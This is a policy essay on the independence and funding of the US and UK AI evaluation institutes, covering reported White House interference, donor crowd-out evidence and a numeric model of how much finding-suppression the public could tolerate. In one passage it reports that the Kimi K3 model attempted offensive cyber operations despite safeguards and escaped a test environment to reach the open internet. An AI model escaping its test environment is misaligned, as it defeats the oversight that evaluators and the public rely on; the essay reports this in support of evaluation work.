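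Members of both parties in Congress asked questions. In late June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify both directors' departures, the removal of documents about testing agreements and the block on reports. He wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall as well as Burns, although the department says Fall's appointment was always temporary.

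Khanna also asked about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study these and publish its findings as appropriate, but the latest assessments reportedly did not cover them. National security is a good reason to withhold instructions for a cyberattack, but not findings about censorship. The omission could, however, be due to a shortage of staff.

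The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross, who had helped to stop the reports, would thus have direct authority over some of the people responsible for them. Similarly, two former officials told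 the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Associated Press reported that some critics worry the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also cites the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" as a reason to distrust its oversight of AI. But OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before the halt became public, and no published evidence shows that a developer asked for the reports to stop. The halt looks like political interference, which a ban on donations couldn't have prevented because the officials involved already controlled the centre's leadership and publications.

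### What closeness to the White House could bring

Others argue that moving closer to President Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, according to the same Associated Press story. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. This argument is more practical, and it is reasonable because a warning about a dangerous model does little good if it doesn't reach anyone who can persuade the developer to delay a release.

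Britain is a mildly encouraging comparison. In July 2026 its government decided to move responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which sits at the centre of government, and three months later the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million. The two decisions may be unrelated, but the move evidently didn't prevent the new funding.

However, a powerful supporter can leave. Susie Wiles coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months as White House chief of staff but no longer holds that post, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes staff upheavals there. Congress also has to approve any increase in the centre's budget. An evaluator that owes its prominence to the president may also hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses him. A critical public report on an American model after the move would be good evidence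 that the centre could still speak freely.

### The case for accepting outside money

The case for letting an underfunded evaluator take private money rests on four claims:

1. Governments need independent assessments of AI models now.
2. Taxes won't pay for enough of them in time.
3. Gifts will add to public spending instead of replacing it.
4. Safeguards can keep the donors' influence small.

Kimi K3 supports the claim of urgency. In July the British and American institutes found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna cites reports that in August it escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. He also cites estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could appear in a freely downloadable one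 within half a year.

Whether public funding can arrive in time depends on the country. The British Treasury's promise suggests that UK AISI doesn't need donors to expand. In the United States, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* cites a news story reporting that lawmakers raised NIST's funding in January 2026 after proposed cuts, but CAISI's share is still at most $10 million. Private money might also be slow if it comes through a foundation, since foundations attached to American agencies have taken years to start work. A direct gift to the Commerce Department would be faster.

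More money also wouldn't solve the centre's main problems in 2026. A gift of $10 million would double its budget, but the donor couldn't appoint a director or lift the halt on reports. The centre might produce more findings that the public never saw. Outside money is most useful to an evaluator that is free to publish but can't afford enough tests.

#### Whether gifts replace public spending

Economists have studied whether governments spend less when someone else pays, though not in AI evaluation. In a 2010 paper in *The Lancet* on developing countries, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it cut its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14, depending on the method. Health aid to groups outside government was associated with higher spending by governments themselves. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data in 2012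 and concluded that the evidence that aid displaced government spending wasn't robust, because it depended heavily on outliers and on how the researchers handled unreliable figures.

American evidence is also mixed. In 1994 Elizabeth Becker and Cotton Lindsay reported that donations to public colleges replaced state funding almost dollar for dollar. Garth Heutel later used the tax returns of a much larger group of nonprofits to test whether private donations affected government grants and vice versa. His estimates suggested that donations reduced grants, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. He found stronger evidence that grants attracted donations, perhaps because donors see a grant as a sign that an organisation is good. If so, a government that wants private help with AI testing might do well to spend more of its own money first.

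Displacement also makes an evaluator more dependent on its donors. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million of public money and a foundation gives it another $5 million. If the government cuts its own funding by 43 cents for each dollar donated, the evaluator ends up with $12.85 million, of which the foundation supplies 39%. If the cut is $1.14 for each dollar, the evaluator ends up with $9.3 million, less than it had before the gift, and the foundation supplies 54% of it.

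Donations have not obviously displaced public funding at UK AISI, since the Treasury promised the institute more money eight months after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project. The Treasury might have promised even more without the donors, but their gifts were small and went to outside researchers, so a large effect seems unlikely. If a donation paid for the institute's own tests, ministers could more easily cut its budget by the same amount.

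#### Whether safeguards are enough

The best evidence that safeguards can work is the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, but most gifts to AI evaluators come with much weaker protection. A donor that can stop giving after a harsh report can still punish the evaluator financially, which the plants in Gujarat could no longer do to their auditors. It is therefore plausible that safeguards keep distortion small when a levy funds the evaluators and they are assigned neutrally, but much less plausible when the money is a voluntary gift and the safeguard is a disclosure page.

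CAISI's year shows that evaluators also need protection from their own governments, which a donor could sometimes provide. Under the 1964 gift law, a foundation could offer the Commerce Department money for tests on condition that the centre publish the results by a fixed date, with exceptions for dangerous details. Officials who wanted to withhold a report would then have to break the agreement or argue that it didn't apply. They could also refuse the gift, and the same law would let a developer attach conditions that served its own interests. Mixed funding therefore doesn't guarantee independence, but it may make an evaluator harder for any one funder to silence.

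### The case for refusing it

Opponents can argue that having a compromised evaluator does more harm than having none. People may trust its verdict and stop looking for problems themselves, and politicians may feel less pressure to pay for something better.

Trust in a compromised approval can weaken other checks, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees, and regulators in other countries relied heavily on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Other regulators became more independent only after the second crash, when China, the EU and others grounded the plane before the FAA did. The EU's regulator also insisted on its own review before letting it fly again.

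But the comparison doesn't show that having no AI institute would be safer. An airline can't fly passengers in an aircraft that no regulator has approved, so the 737 MAX would have stayed on the ground without the FAA's approval. American developers can release a model without any institute's approval, so closing CAISI would remove the reassurance it provides without preventing any releases.

Without a public evaluator, companies and politicians would also keep offering their own reassurances, and people would have less evidence to judge them by. In September 2026 President Trump held a signing ceremony for a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and called it "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies'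 compliance.

There is little evidence on whether an AI institute's verdict makes others check less. After the institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, outside testers kept testing it and reported the model's escape the following month. That is encouraging, but the institutes' verdict was unfavourable, so it gave testers no reason to stop. Favourable verdicts are more worrying. When Anthropic quoted the American centre's praise for its safeguards in June, customers couldn't read the report behind it. Some may have decided they didn't need their own tests, though nobody seems to have studied this.

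A donor-funded AI institute could ease political pressure by letting ministers say they had dealt with the problem. Richard Olney used similar reasoning in 1892 when he advised keeping a nominal railway regulator. Drug regulation gives the worry some support, since company fees now cover most of the FDA's drug work and Congress would find them hard to replace. But neglecting an institute doesn't reliably lead to public funding either. CAISI's problems led to letters and bills in 2026, while its allocation stayed at $10 million. UK AISI got a large increase after showing what a well-funded institute could do.

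### When a compromised institute still helps

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much suppression the public could tolerate. Suppose that AI models have 100 serious faults, and that customers, academics and journalists would find and report 30 of them without a public institute. A new institute finds 60 but suppresses some to please a funder. Everyone else stops checking because they trust the institute's approval, so the public learns only what the institute reports.

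If the institute suppresses a third of its 60 findings, it reports 40 faults. The other checkers would have reported 30, so the public is better off by ten. If the institute suppresses 60%, it reports 24 and the public is worse off by six. The break-even point is 50%.

The other checkers probably wouldn't all stop. The table shows what happens if some of their work continues, assuming that a fault's chance of being found by outsiders doesn't depend on whether the institute reports it. For example, outsiders working at half strength would find 15% of all faults. If the institute reported 40 of 100 faults, outsiders would find 15% of the other 60, adding nine for a total of 49.

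| Outside checking that continues | Faults reported if the institute suppresses a third | Faults reported if it suppresses 60% | Break-even suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 | 50% |
| A quarter | 44.5 | 29.7 | 59% |
| Half | 49 | 35.4 | 71% |
| All | 58 | 46.8 | 100% |

Even an institute that suppresses 60% of its findings does some good if a little more than a quarter of outside checking continues. The argument for having no institute therefore depends heavily on how much others trust the institute. An institute could limit the damage by stating plainly what it didn't test and by refusing to let developers present its results as general approval.

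The table is somewhat too optimistic if outsiders tend to find the same faults as the institute. If outsiders found only faults that the institute also found, the break-even point at half strength would fall from 71% to 67%, because some of their work would duplicate what the institute had already reported.

The kind of fault the institute hides matters more, and a funder has the most reason to hide the worst ones. Suppose again that nobody else checks and that the institute hides 20 of its 60 findings, but that each hidden fault would cause three times as much harm as each of the 40 it reports. If the faults it missed are as harmful on average as those it found, its reports cover only 24% of the total harm. Outsiders would have covered 30% if they had found a typical mix, so the public would be less safe than before despite hearing about ten more faults.

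Private repairs strengthen the case for a compromised institute. An institute that keeps a fault out of its public report may still tell the developer, who may fix it. If the institute suppresses 36 of its 60 findings and developers repair half of those, the public benefits from 18 repairs as well as 24 reports. The total of 42 is better than 30, even if outsiders have stopped checking. But outsiders can't confirm repairs that nobody discloses, and a developer could claim credit for fixes it never made.

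A government deciding whether to accept a gift should compare the result with what its institute could do on public money alone. Suppose a small, tax-funded institute would find 40 faults and report all of them, and a gift would let it find 60. If outsiders stop checking in both cases, the gift is worth taking only if the larger institute suppresses less than a third of its findings. But if officials hid half of the findings for political reasons, the small institute would report 20 faults and the larger one 30, even if its donors never interfered. Even with the gift, the public would then hear about only as many faults as it would have with no institute at all.
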